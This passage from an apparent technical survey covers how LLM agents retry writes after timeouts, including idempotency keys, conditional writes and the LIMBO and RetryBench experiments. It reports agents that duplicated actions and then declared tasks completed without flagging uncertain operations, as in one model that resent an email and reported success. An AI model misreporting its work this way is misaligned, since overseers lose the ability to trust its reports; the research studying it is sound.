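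With a key, the agent in the example sends its second request at 40 seconds and the service makes the charge at 40.4. When the original request leaves the queue at 90 seconds, the service has already used the key, so it does nothing and the customer pays only once. The list's lag doesn't matter because the agent never has to read the list.

The acknowledgement must come from whoever does the work. Helland warns that a transport-level acknowledgement shows only that the next machine has received the message, and a service may pass the work to another. If an agent treats "request received" as "charge made" and stops, the customer may never be charged.

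### When keys fail

Once a service deletes a key, it treats any later request with that key as new. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours under API v1, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. Suppose a service with a 30-minute window receives the agent's retry at 40 seconds and makes the charge, and the original request then arrives after 35 minutes. The customer pays twice despite the shared key. About 26% of the delays in LIMBO's distribution would be long enough to cause this. Nothing suggests that Chargebee's requests are delayed that long, but a key still works reliably only if the delay has a limit, because the service must keep the key for longer than any copy of the request can stay in transit. This is far easier than making the agent wait, since storing a key for a day costs the service very little, while a day's delay may make the agent's task fail.

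A service can't always delete a key as soon as the agent has its answer, as the two generals problem shows. Two generals must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. However many confirmations they exchange, the sender of the last one can't know whether it arrived. Likewise, a service can't determine whether the agent received its acknowledgement unless the agent confirms it, and that confirmation may also be lost. A service that required confirmation before deleting keys would have to store some of them forever. Although keys don't solve the generals' problem, they make it harmless for a while, because an agent that missed the answer can ask again.

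The agent must also stop retrying in time. If a payment request times out on a Friday and the agent waits until Monday for a manager's approval, repeating the request with the old key may create a second charge, and a new key offers no protection either. Stripe advises against retrying with either key after 24 hours. The developer should look up the payment and the request's history. If the outcome is still unclear, the developer should contact Stripe support before repeating anything.

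An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the first attempt carried it. If the agent sends a plain request, gets a timeout and then adds a key to the retry, the service cannot connect the two. The agent must therefore send a key with every request, including those that seem to succeed, because a request can be delivered twice without an error that would prompt the agent to add one.

The retry also has to use the same key as the first attempt. Stripe's client software can create keys for the retries it makes within a single call. But if a model calls the tool again after an error, the software treats this as a separate call, which won't share a key with the first unless the developer has supplied one. Stripe tells developers to store a key for each operation and pass it to every attempt, even after a restart. In Li's experiment, the duplicates that remained when every service accepted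 keys came from agents that had sent no key at first or changed it for the retry. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action and use it in place of any key the model supplies.

Mansoor and colleagues have the harness compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to a bucket. The same inputs always give the same key, so the harness doesn't need to store it. But if the buckets are a minute long and the agent sends its first request 30 seconds into one, a retry 40 seconds later falls into the next bucket and gets a new key. The key also changes if the model rewords the description of the charge. With longer buckets, fewer retries fall into a new bucket, but a customer who deliberately buys the same thing twice within one bucket gets it only once.

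Even with a correct key, an agent may not learn whether its request succeeded. If a request ends in a 500 error, Stripe's API v1 saves that error under the key and returns it for every repeat. The key still prevents a second charge, but the agent can't tell from the repeats whether the first one went through. Li's proof excludes this case by assuming that repeats return the original outcome. Stripe's newer API v2 comes closer to meeting that assumption because it tries to finish failed or partly completed work when the client repeats the request.

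Finally, the service itself must avoid repeating a request's effects, which is hard if some of them occur in other systems. Within one database, it can save the key and the effect in a single transaction, so that either both exist or neither does. In FoundationDB's *Automatic Idempotency*, a program increases a counter only if its unique identifier is absent, and writes the identifier in the same transaction. This roughly doubles the work, and identifiers pile up if clients fail before deleting them. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* also treats changes to a local database as the easy case. A payment service that must call a bank has the same problem as the agent, because the bank's response can be lost too. Brooker (2014) knows of no neat general solution for all outside effects and suspects that none exists. The payment service can at best send the bank a key of its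 own, if the bank accepts one.

### Conditional writes and status queries

A conditional write prevents duplicates by checking the state of the record instead of a stored key. The request includes a condition, which the service tests before making the change. In the HTTP standard that Fielding edited in 2014, this mechanism protects against lost updates, where one client accidentally overwrites another's work. *412 precondition failed* gives two examples: a request that creates an article only if none exists at that address, and one that edits an article only if its version has not changed since the client read it. If the condition fails, the server changes nothing and returns error 412.

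An agent could create the charge at an address made from the invoice number, only if nothing exists there. The retry creates the charge at 40 seconds, so the original request fails this condition at 90 seconds. Li's first proof doesn't apply to this method because a repeated request no longer has an effect. The method needs no expiry date as long as the record stays in place.

LIMBO's ticket service can change a ticket's status only if the current status is what the agent expects, but this check may still let a delayed request through. Suppose an agent asks to change a ticket from open to resolved and the request is delayed. The agent's retry succeeds at 40 seconds, the customer reopens the ticket at 60, and at 90 the original request finds the ticket open and resolves it again. Checking a version number instead would have prevented this, because the number never returns to an earlier value.

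A 412 error after a lost response is also ambiguous, because the agent's own first attempt may have made the change that caused it. An agent trying to add ten units to a stock record may add them twice if it responds to the error by reading the new version and adding ten to it. Some servers ignore conditions. In a 2025 message to the HTTP standard's mailing list, Strauss quotes the view that most servers will not support the header for version checks, so clients can't expect a server to follow it.

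With a status query, the agent asks what happened to a particular request instead of looking for its effect among other records, so it does not confuse its own charge with a colleague's. Microsoft's *Handling transaction commit failures* describes such a design for programs that use its Entity Framework database software. The software adds a table to the database and writes a row there for every transaction, so the program can look for the row after a broken connection. The database company Couchbase puts some of this information into the error itself. Its *transactions error handling* describes one error that means the transaction ran out of time and definitely did not commit, and another that means the outcome is ambiguous.

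But a status query can have the same problem as the list of charges. At 35 seconds, the service in the example might correctly report that it has no record of the request, because the request is still in a queue that the query doesn't cover. The answer becomes conclusive if the service also blocks the identifier when it finds no record, so that the original request fails when it arrives. The agent can then safely send a new request under a new identifier.

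## A large experiment on writes with unknown outcomes

Li's proof shows that an agent that always finishes its task will sometimes repeat a write that was only late. The same study, *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (September 2026), also measured how often current agents do this and how many duplicates they cause when a simple check would have been enough. It covered 25,930 episodes in LIMBO, where an episode is one agent's attempt at one task. Li wanted to know whether the model, the harness or the tool contract has to prevent duplicates. A tool contract is what a service promises about a call, such as whether repeating it is safe, how to check it and how far reads lag.

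### How an episode works

LIMBO simulates six services at a fictional company, with the following contracts:

| Service | Typical write | Accepts an idempotency key | Read-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Publish a post | Mastodon only | Current for LinkedIn, up to 3 minutes late for Weibo, none for X |
| Billing | Charge a customer | Yes | Current |
| Tickets | Create a ticket | No | List is current, search up to 2 minutes late |
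| Email | Send a message | No | Sent folder up to 2 minutes late |
| Database | Insert rows | No | Current |
| Deployments | Release a new software version | No | Current |

Of the eleven kinds of write that are harmful to repeat, two accept a key, which Li considers generous compared with many real services. A few other writes, such as refunding a charge, are idempotent without one.

The tasks come from twelve templates, which Li filled with different names and amounts. One asks for a charge to each of several customers and a summary email, and the longest involves about ten writes. Every instruction ends with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. In each episode with a fault, LIMBO applies the fault to one chosen write:

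| Fault | What the service does | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Nothing | Timeout |
| Genuine 500 error | Nothing | 500 error |
| Lost acknowledgement | Carries out the write at once | Timeout |
| Misleading 500 error | Carries out the write at once | 500 error |
| Late commit, fixed delay | Carries out the write 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout |
| Late commit, varying delay | Carries out the write 40 seconds to two hours after the agent sent it | Timeout |
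| Partial batch | Inserts the first half of the rows | Timeout |
| Redelivery | Carries out the write twice | Success |
| Four explicit faults: busy service, too many requests, outage, changed input format | Nothing | An error that makes the failure clear |

In addition to using the services' tools, the agent can wait for up to 15 minutes of simulated time, ask a simulated human operator a question, or finish. The operator always answers truthfully. To finish, the agent gives a status (completed, partial or failed), a short summary and a list of operations whose outcome it is unsure about. A grading program then compares the task with a ledger of every effect that occurred, so a duplicate post counts even if the agent deleted it later.

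The experiment depends on agents being unable to tell which fault they faced. Li tested this with pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the timed-out write had taken effect. The agent's next action was of the same kind in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of the same episode. The agents' actions therefore differed no more between the two situations than they did by chance between runs of the same episode.

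### Duplicates by fault

Li pooled six frontier models for the main results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7. These models duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement, 56% with late commits at the fixed delay, and 74% with redelivery.

The first figure is low because the agents nearly always read back after a timeout, found that the write had taken effect, and moved on. When a request had been lost or refused, they completed the task in 99% of episodes and made duplicates in 0.6%. They made duplicates in 0.4% of episodes with explicit faults and in none without a fault.

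A misleading 500 error was harder for the frontier models, which duplicated 8% of writes after one. Two weaker models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI Code 1.1 Flash, duplicated 47% of writes after such an error and 18% after a lost acknowledgement. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a 500 error, immediately sent the email again and reported the task as completed. The first email had gone out, and LIMBO's mail service cannot recall messages.

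The table gives each model's duplicate rate and, in the last column, the share of episodes with a fault in which every required effect happened exactly once.

| Model | Duplicates when an immediate read-back can settle the outcome | Duplicates, late commit | Duplicates, redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
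| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, completed only 87% of its planned episodes because of a usage limit, so Li left it out of the pooled figures.

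The redelivery column is almost constant because nothing prompts the agent to act. A duplicate occurs whenever the write is harmful to repeat and the agent attached no key beforehand. The 74% therefore depends mostly on which writes Li included, and a set of tasks with more billing and fewer emails would have given a lower number.

Results could vary more between models when the write committed late. In 297 episodes the agent resent the write within a minute of the timeout, usually after an accurate check made too early, and 69% of those episodes ended in a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited a minute or more made a duplicate. Nearly all of them used read-backs that lag, and they waited for the documented lag, counting from the error. They read too early because they didn't allow for the request's own delay.

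Agents that never sent the write again did much better, and only 1% of their 84 episodes went wrong. GPT-6 Astra had to post the same LinkedIn announcement that Claude Opus 5.5 posted twice in the run described earlier, with the same timeout and late commit. It published the Weibo post, found nothing in the LinkedIn list and asked the operator instead of posting again, so the announcement appeared once.

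### How much depends on the model and how much on the contract

To compare the influence of the model, the contract and the type of fault, Li fitted regressions that predict whether an episode contains a duplicate. The measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo-R²,

R² = 1 − ln L / ln L₀,

where L is the probability that the regression assigns to the observed outcomes and L₀ is the probability they get from a regression that knows only the overall duplicate rate. A value of 0 means that the factors do not help to predict duplicates. Li then divided the R² among the factors by the Shapley method, which adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit.

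Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model alone gives an R² of 0.30, the contract alone gives 0.20 and both together give 0.40. The model adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.20 when it comes second, an average of 0.25. The contract adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, an average of 0.15. The model then accounts for 0.25/0.40, or about 63%, of the variance the regression explains.

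| Share of explained variance | Faults that a read-back can settle | Late commit and redelivery | All of these together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% | 9% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% | 36% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| Total pseudo-R² | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Duplicate rate | 11% | 66% | 38% |

The faults in the first column are lost acknowledgements, misleading 500 errors and partial batches. A careful agent can recover from these without help from the service, and the models differ in how careful they are. For late commits and redelivery, the outcome depends on whether the write is safe to repeat.

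These shares depend on which models and contracts Li included. Adding weaker models increases the share explained by the model, and adding more varied contracts increases the share explained by the contract. In the experiment on production harnesses, which used only frontier models, the model's share for the first group of faults was 39% and the contract's was 42%. The 81% is more robust, since the contract's corresponding share in that experiment was 88%. It also agrees with the proof, which holds for any agent.

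Li ran three production harnesses (GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the Hermes agent) and a minimal loop on the same tasks. All four duplicated 26% to 30% of writes. The harness explained 3% of the variance for faults where a read-back can show whether the write took effect, and none for the others, though Li had expected at least 10%. The harnesses differed mainly in token use. Codex used about 153,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per episode, and the minimal loop used 12,000.

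*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences between harnesses in how well they handled injected tool faults, using two open models in three agent frameworks. The two results do not really conflict. Iannillo and colleagues scored the quality of the finished work, and most of their faults were explicit errors that never went away, which favors frameworks that give up cleanly or try another tool. Li counted duplicates, gave every harness the same opening instructions and, where possible, allowed only LIMBO's tools, which removed some of the differences between harnesses.

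### When a read-back does harm

After a lost acknowledgement, agents that checked before retrying made far more duplicates when read-backs lagged than when they were current (the 13.4% and 0.8% given earlier). Li had predicted this before collecting the data. Stating the lags in the tool descriptions did help the agents, since the duplicate rate across 216 matched episodes rose from 22% to 34% when Li removed every statement about lag and consistency. Warning on each write that repeating it was unsafe did not help, and the duplicate rate was 24%.

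More surprisingly, frontier models made fewer duplicates when they had no read-back. The next table covers the four faults in which the write takes effect at least partly: lost acknowledgements, misleading errors, partial batches and late commits.

| What the contract offers | Duplicates by frontier models |
|---|---|
| The write is idempotent | 0.0% |
| Accepts an idempotency key | 1.5% |
| Harmful to repeat, no read-back | 13% |
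| Harmful to repeat, current read-back | 28% |
| Harmful to repeat, lagging read-back | 31% |

Agents that could not check asked the operator in 87% of episodes, and the operator told them what had happened. Agents that could check did so in 96% of episodes when the read-back was current and 89% when it lagged. They then relied on the read-back, which could not show a request still in transit. Li concludes that such a read-back is worse than none.

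That conclusion holds only under certain conditions, because the 13% comes from a single kind of write, posting on X, and a truthful operator is always available in LIMBO. At a company whose operators are asleep, tasks that ended correctly in LIMBO would be left unfinished. In a separate test where the operator never replied, the overall duplicate rate stayed about the same, at 26% against 28%, so the agents did not usually resend the write when they got no reply. The current read-back also did well on the faults it can settle, and most of its 28% comes from late commits. A service would gain more from keeping the read-back and telling agents what it cannot show.

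Li also estimated how much a lagging or missing read-back raises the odds of a duplicate, after allowing for the model and the fault. In one regression, the odds were 6.4 times as high as for writes that accept a key, are idempotent or have a current read-back. A second regression, which made more allowance for the small number of templates, put them at 2.9 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 6.0. It is fairly clear that the odds are higher, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

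### Instructions, automatic retries and a guard

Li tried several remedies on four models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI Code 1.1 Flash. The simplest was a longer prompt with instructions not to treat a timeout as a failure, to check before repeating an action, to respect documented delays, to reuse keys and to ask a human when in doubt. This raised exactly-once success from 59% to 67% for MAI Code and from 74% to 77% for Gemini. Claude stayed at 77%, and GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 78%. The stronger models already followed most of these practices without the longer prompt. A reminder to think step by step after each error did not help any of the four.

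Automatic retries lowered exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Many client programs resend a request after a timeout or server error without involving the program that called them, and Li built a wrapper that did this up to three times. Every lost acknowledgement then caused a duplicate write before the model saw anything, so a more capable model cannot compensate. GPT-6 Sol and Claude both scored 51% under automatic retries. Stripe's client software avoids these duplicates by sending idempotency keys, but most of LIMBO's services ignore them.

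Li also wrote a guard, a layer of under 200 lines of code between the agent and the tools. It builds on the wrapper by Mansoor and colleagues that checks for an effect before allowing a retry. It adds four things:

- It attaches a key wherever the service accepts one.
- It checks again after the documented lag has passed.
- It blocks repeats of writes that it cannot check and tells the agent to ask the operator.
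- It adds a note to ambiguous errors saying that the outcome is unknown.

The guard raised MAI Code from 59% to 76%, about level with the frontier models, but did not help Claude and slightly lowered GPT-6 Sol, from 79% to 76%. Under late commits, GPT-6 Sol's duplicates rose from 50% to 71% of episodes. The guard's note to the model said that the guard would verify before any identical retry. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. The note gave the model a reason to stop asking the operator, which was the only strategy that worked, because the guard's check couldn't detect a request in transit any better than the model's own check could. Li suggests that such a layer should attach keys silently, or report that an outcome is uncertain without offering to resolve it.

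Two reference versions of the guard could read LIMBO's hidden records, so they show the best results this approach can reach. One checked each write against the true current state, like a perfect linearizable read, and reached 80% exactly-once success. The other could also see requests still in transit and reached 87%. It still produced duplicates in 105 episodes, and in 95% of them the cause was redelivery of writes that accept no key, which no program on the caller's side can prevent.

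### Waiting compared with keys

In another test, the harness waited for the assumed maximum request delay plus the documented lag before checking and allowing a retry. Li compared this with a second version of LIMBO in which every write that is harmful to repeat accepts a key. "Minutes" is the average length of an episode in simulated time, and a dash marks a combination Li did not run.

| Approach | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Minutes | Exactly-once success, delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours | Minutes |
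|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | – | – | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Guard that sees requests in transit | 100% | 2.3 | 99% | 19.5 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
| Keys on every write, with Li's guard | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

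When the delay is short and fixed, waiting works very well, better than keys as agents actually used them, and adds about a minute. But the wait has to be longer than the true delay, and a one-minute wait did almost no better than having no rule.

When delays vary, the gain from waiting is easy to predict. Episodes whose delay is shorter than the wait should all succeed, and the rest should succeed about as often as the agent does alone, or 34% of the time. A five-minute wait covers half of the delays Li drew, so it should succeed in 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.34 = 67% of episodes, which is what Li measured. The same calculation gives 88% for an hour's wait, but Li measured 84%. With varying delays, a program reached 99% only when it had the exact time each request would take effect, and its episodes still took 19.5 minutes on average.

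Keys did nearly as well in about a minute. Offering a key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% across all the faults Li included, from 61% to 9% for late commits, and from 74% to 7% for redelivery. When the guard attached the keys, redelivery caused no duplicates, but the rate for late commits was still 7%. In a further test in all four harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated 35% to 37% of writes under the original contracts and none when every write accepted a key.

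Li programmed the simulated services to honour keys, so a correctly used key was certain to work. The experiment showed that agents do use keys, attaching one in 98% of episodes in which every write accepted one, although the instructions did not mention them. In 432 late-commit episodes, the agent resent the write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. In the remaining two, the agent made up a new key for the retry, once by adding a suffix to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

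Models may be less reliable with keys when their input is messier. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, a timed-out request, its valid key and a second key that did not belong to the request. Luna retried with the right key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose the right key every time. Luna's errors support Li's proposal that the harness, rather than the model, should keep track of the key for each action.

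A key also doesn't reveal the outcome of an interrupted action unless something checks for it. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, fed stored model outputs through an agent harness and crashed it at chosen moments. One version used keys but had no procedure for checking afterwards what the interrupted action had done. It made no duplicates, but it left the outcome unresolved in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the action took effect. This problem hardly arises in LIMBO, because the agent is still running and can resend the request with the same key.

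Few agents today have keys on every write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a service mark a tool as safe to repeat, but according to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), the mark is optional, nothing enforces it, and it does not provide a key. Li recommends that such standards add a key to every tool that is harmful to repeat, a status query for every write, and documented limits on lag and processing time.

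### What the agents reported

In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes contained at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a person reading those reports would have had no reason to look further. The agent could hardly have known about duplicates caused by redelivery. After a timeout, however, it could have reported the uncertainty, because it had seen the timeout and sent the same request twice, and the final form asked directly for operations with uncertain outcomes.

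Agents did not take more care when a mistake was permanent. After an ambiguous error, they repeated an irreversible write (an email or a ticket comment) without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and a reversible write in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance. Li aimed to show that the two rates were within five percentage points of each other, but the data were inconclusive on that too.

Li then removed the sentence asking for everything to happen exactly once and reran the same episodes with six models.

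| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that a read-back can settle | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

Most of the first increase came from the weaker models, which went from 29% to 51%, while the frontier models went from 4% to 7%. People rarely tell an assistant to do something exactly once, because they take it for granted, so the second column is probably closer to ordinary use. The 0.5% for lost acknowledgements comes from agents that had been explicitly warned. Rewording the rest of the prompt made no difference.

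### How far the results carry over

LIMBO's services follow the documented behaviour of real ones, but Li chose how often each fault occurs and how long each delay lasts. The 56% for late commits depends on a 90-second delay. If the requests had taken effect after five seconds, many of the agents' ordinary checks would have found them, at least where the read-back returned current data.

Any average over faults, including the drop from 28% to 4%, depends just as much on the mix of faults. Iannillo and colleagues sorted failure reports from 1,774 public MCP projects. About 71% were explicit errors, which in LIMBO almost never cause duplicates, and about 10% were late or missing responses. These reports cannot show how often late commits occur, because people report failures that they can reproduce, and they cannot reproduce a response that went missing once. LIMBO's rates are best read as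 what happens once a given fault has occurred.

The effective sample is also smaller than 25,930 episodes, because episodes from the same template resemble one another. Li corrected for this with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of episodes, m is the average number per template and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 episodes spread over twelve templates, m is about 8.3. If ρ were 0.2, those episodes would carry as much information as about 41 independent ones. The resulting intervals are wide. GPT-6 Astra's late-commit rate of 25% could be from 13% to 42%, and GPT-6 Sol's 46% from 30% to 63%, so the table doesn't support ranking models with similar rates. The gap between 0.5% and 56% is far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

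Li registered the hypotheses and methods before the main experiment and labels the analyses added afterwards as exploratory. These include the split of the variance into two groups of faults, the test of waiting, the test of keys on every write, the removal of the "exactly once" sentence and a new method for computing intervals. Li originally planned one pooled analysis, which attributes 9% of the explained variance to the model and 36% to the contract. The split is still persuasive because it follows the proof's distinction between outcomes that a read-back can reveal and outcomes that it cannot. Li used the comparison of current and lagging reads and the figures on final reports to test predictions made in advance. Li also published the predictions that failed, including one that the guard would cut duplicates to 2% or less in every harness.

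Li, the only author, works at Microsoft, whose products were among those tested. Copilot CLI belongs to GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and MAI Code 1.1 Flash is now in production in GitHub Copilot, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash*. The results don't favor either product. MAI Code had the lowest exactly-once success of any model except GPT-4.1, and Copilot CLI performed like its competitors. A bigger concern is that Li alone designed the services, tasks, grading and guard, so a mistaken assumption in one could easily recur in the others. Li released the benchmark and the record of every episode, so other researchers can check the work.

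LIMBO treats an idempotent write as safe, and its agents made no duplicates with such writes. Li (2026), in *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*, later tested real MCP tools for files, the version-control system Git and a document database, and found that an error can occur even without duplicates. In the Git test, a request to stage a change (mark it for the next commit) got stuck, and a retry succeeded. A later reset unstaged the change, but then the stuck request ran and staged it again. The tool was idempotent, since staging twice has the same effect as staging once, but the later instruction was still lost. This happened in three of nine runs without protection, all in the scenario where a reset followed the staging, and it didn't happen when the harness waited for the old request before continuing. The runs were too few and too deliberately arranged to show how common the problem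 is, but they show that LIMBO's main measure, a count of duplicates, would miss it.

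## Smaller experiments on the decision to retry

LIMBO let an agent check, wait or ask the operator many times before finishing. Several smaller studies focus on the step right after an ambiguous error, when the model or a program around it must decide whether to resend the request.

### Checking before every retry

Mansoor and colleagues gave the decision to a program. Their wrapper, which Li later extended into LIMBO's guard, sits between the model and its tools and handles each write as follows:

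1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, it passes that on to the model.
3. If the response is ambiguous, such as a timeout, it waits and then runs a verifier, a read-only check written for that kind of action.
4. If the verifier returns "true", the action has had its intended effect, and the wrapper reports success.
5. If the verifier returns "false", the wrapper sends the request again with the same key.
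6. If the verifier returns "unknown", the wrapper checks again later without resending.
7. If the wrapper runs out of attempts, it reports failure.

The verifier can return "unknown" because read-backs sometimes lag. A verifier limited to true and false has to treat an empty list as false, which is how the four-charge run went wrong. But a verifier can return "unknown" only if its author knew that the list might be out of date. Even then, the wrapper reports a series of unknowns to the model as a failed action, and the model may reasonably call the tool again.

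The experiment used one model, Google's small Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated office tasks. In the first, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends one welcome message. In the second, it updates an invoice row, creates a matching record and marks the record as recorded. The simulator injected timeouts after dispatch, lagging reads, half-finished writes and conflicts with other programs' changes. Each combination of task, fault level and method had 25 runs, for 300 in all. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate side effect.

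| Task | Timeout probability | Duplicates without the wrapper | Duplicates with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 5% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | 20% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | 35% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | 5% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | 20% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Invoice | 35% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Mansoor and colleagues call the reduction significant in every setting, but two of their p-values are just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The wrapper probably helped in those cases too, since all six differences are in the same direction. The rates are imprecise, though, and even zero duplicates in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

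Task success improved significantly in only one setting, the customer task under the heaviest faults, where it rose from 64% to 100%. However, 20% of the runs behind the 100% figure had duplicates, even though the task called for exactly one welcome message. The success formula for this task checks the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages, so a run that welcomed the customer twice could pass.

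### Why the wrapper's gains were so large

The agent without the wrapper was prompted to retry failed calls directly, without checking or using idempotency keys. An agent that follows this prompt repeats every write that times out, so the fault settings largely determine its duplicate rate. If the customer task takes three calls and each has a 35% chance of timing out, at least one call times out in 1 − 0.65³ = 73% of runs. The measured duplicate rate was 72%. At the lower fault levels, the same calculation gives 49% and 14%, and the measured rates were 44% and 20%.

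The 72% therefore measures the harm from blind retrying at a chosen fault rate, not how often agents retry blindly on their own. In LIMBO, frontier models nearly always checked before retrying, even without a wrapper.

In a separate test on the customer task, at the middle fault level, Mansoor and colleagues included a version that checks but never retries. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and made duplicates in 20%, compared with 72% and 28% for the full wrapper and 58% and 42% for the blind agent. They don't give the number of runs, so the eight-point difference between the check-only version and the full wrapper may be chance. They conclude that checking accounts for most of the benefit and that retries need care.

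The simulator makes that conclusion look stronger than it is, because its faults don't include lost requests. Its timeouts occur after the service has started or finished the work, so an agent that gives up instead of retrying usually loses little. The success and duplicate rates also add up to 100% for all three versions, which suggests that no run failed because the work was left undone.

### Scoring one decision in several possible worlds

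An agent that retries blindly gets the right result whenever the first request was lost, so a correct result in a test can easily come from luck rather than judgement. RetryBench, by Liu and colleagues, addresses this by scoring a single decision against every situation that could have produced what the agent saw.

In RetryBench, an agent asks a service to perform a software task, such as opening an issue or publishing a release. The call times out, and a lookup returns "not found". The model then chooses one action, which RetryBench replays in three scenarios consistent with this result but hidden from the model: the request failed, the request commits late, or the action was completed but the lookup is out of date. The table gives the number of times the task took effect after everything settled. The correct number is one.

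| Choice | Request ended without effect | Request still running | Effect exists, lookup out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with no key or a different one | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, or leave the outcome unresolved | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Declare the task complete | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry a is justified under the following rule, where W is the set of worlds that fit the observation and the tool contract:

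Admit(a) = Protected(a) ∨ ∀w ∈ W: Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)

A retry is supported only if the key protects it or if, in every possible world, the original request has ended and had no effect. A "not found" result that may be out of date never meets the second condition. RetryBench therefore marks an unprotected retry after such a result as unsupported, even if it happens to work.

GPT-5.6 Luna's 40 decisions with an invalid "candidate recovery key" in the prompt show how the scoring works. Luna used the valid key in 10 of them, retried with the wrong key in 11 and left the outcome unresolved in 19. Replayed in three worlds, the 40 decisions give 120 outcomes:

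- The 11 wrong-key retries each produce a duplicate in two worlds, or 22 duplicates.
- The 19 unresolved decisions each leave the work undone in one world, or 19 omissions.
- The remaining 79 outcomes have exactly one effect.

A test that injected only lost requests would have scored all 11 wrong-key retries as successes.

Counting only duplicates would miss the decisions that Luna left unresolved. When the prompt called the second key an "unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna never used it, so there were no duplicates. But it retried with the right key in only 22 of 40 decisions and left the rest unresolved. With "alternative key string", there were also no duplicates, and Luna retried with the right key in 39 of 40. Liu and colleagues then tried three new phrasings of each type. Luna chose the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the phrase contained "recovery key", 113 when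 it was a neutral "key string" and 117 when there was no second key. The effect therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, although small changes in wording still mattered. Luna chose the right key in 39 of 40 decisions with "not suggested for use", but in 25 with "not an endorsement".

In a second study, the prompt offered no key, so every retry was unsupported. Models chose "retry" less often when it was listed first among the four options. GPT-5.6 Terra chose it 79% of the time when it came first and 97% otherwise, while GPT-5.4 chose it 56% of the time when it came first and 78% otherwise. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

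These models answered with reasoning turned off and at most 256 tokens of output, which probably made them more sensitive to wording. The three worlds are also weighted equally, regardless of how often each occurs in real services. The largest limitation is that the experiments test one decision rather than a whole task. In a RetryBench control, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, yet it duplicated 65% of late commits in LIMBO. The settings differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a LIMBO agent has to continue after its first cautious choice and can still resend the request ten steps later.

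RetryBench extends an idea from Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026). As Liu and colleagues describe it, Sun's test gives an agent the same response in two matched worlds, one where the action took effect and one where it did not. An agent that always retries without a key fails in the first world, and one that never retries fails in the second, so neither fixed rule passes the test. RetryBench adds requests that are still running and out-of-date reads. Swamy's IdempotencyBench (2026), also described by Liu and colleagues, compares the duplicate effects that different retry systems produce.

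### Runtimes that treat a task as a transaction

Three projects try to make an agent's actions all-or-nothing, like a database transaction, either by preparing to undo them or by delaying them until the whole task looks sound.

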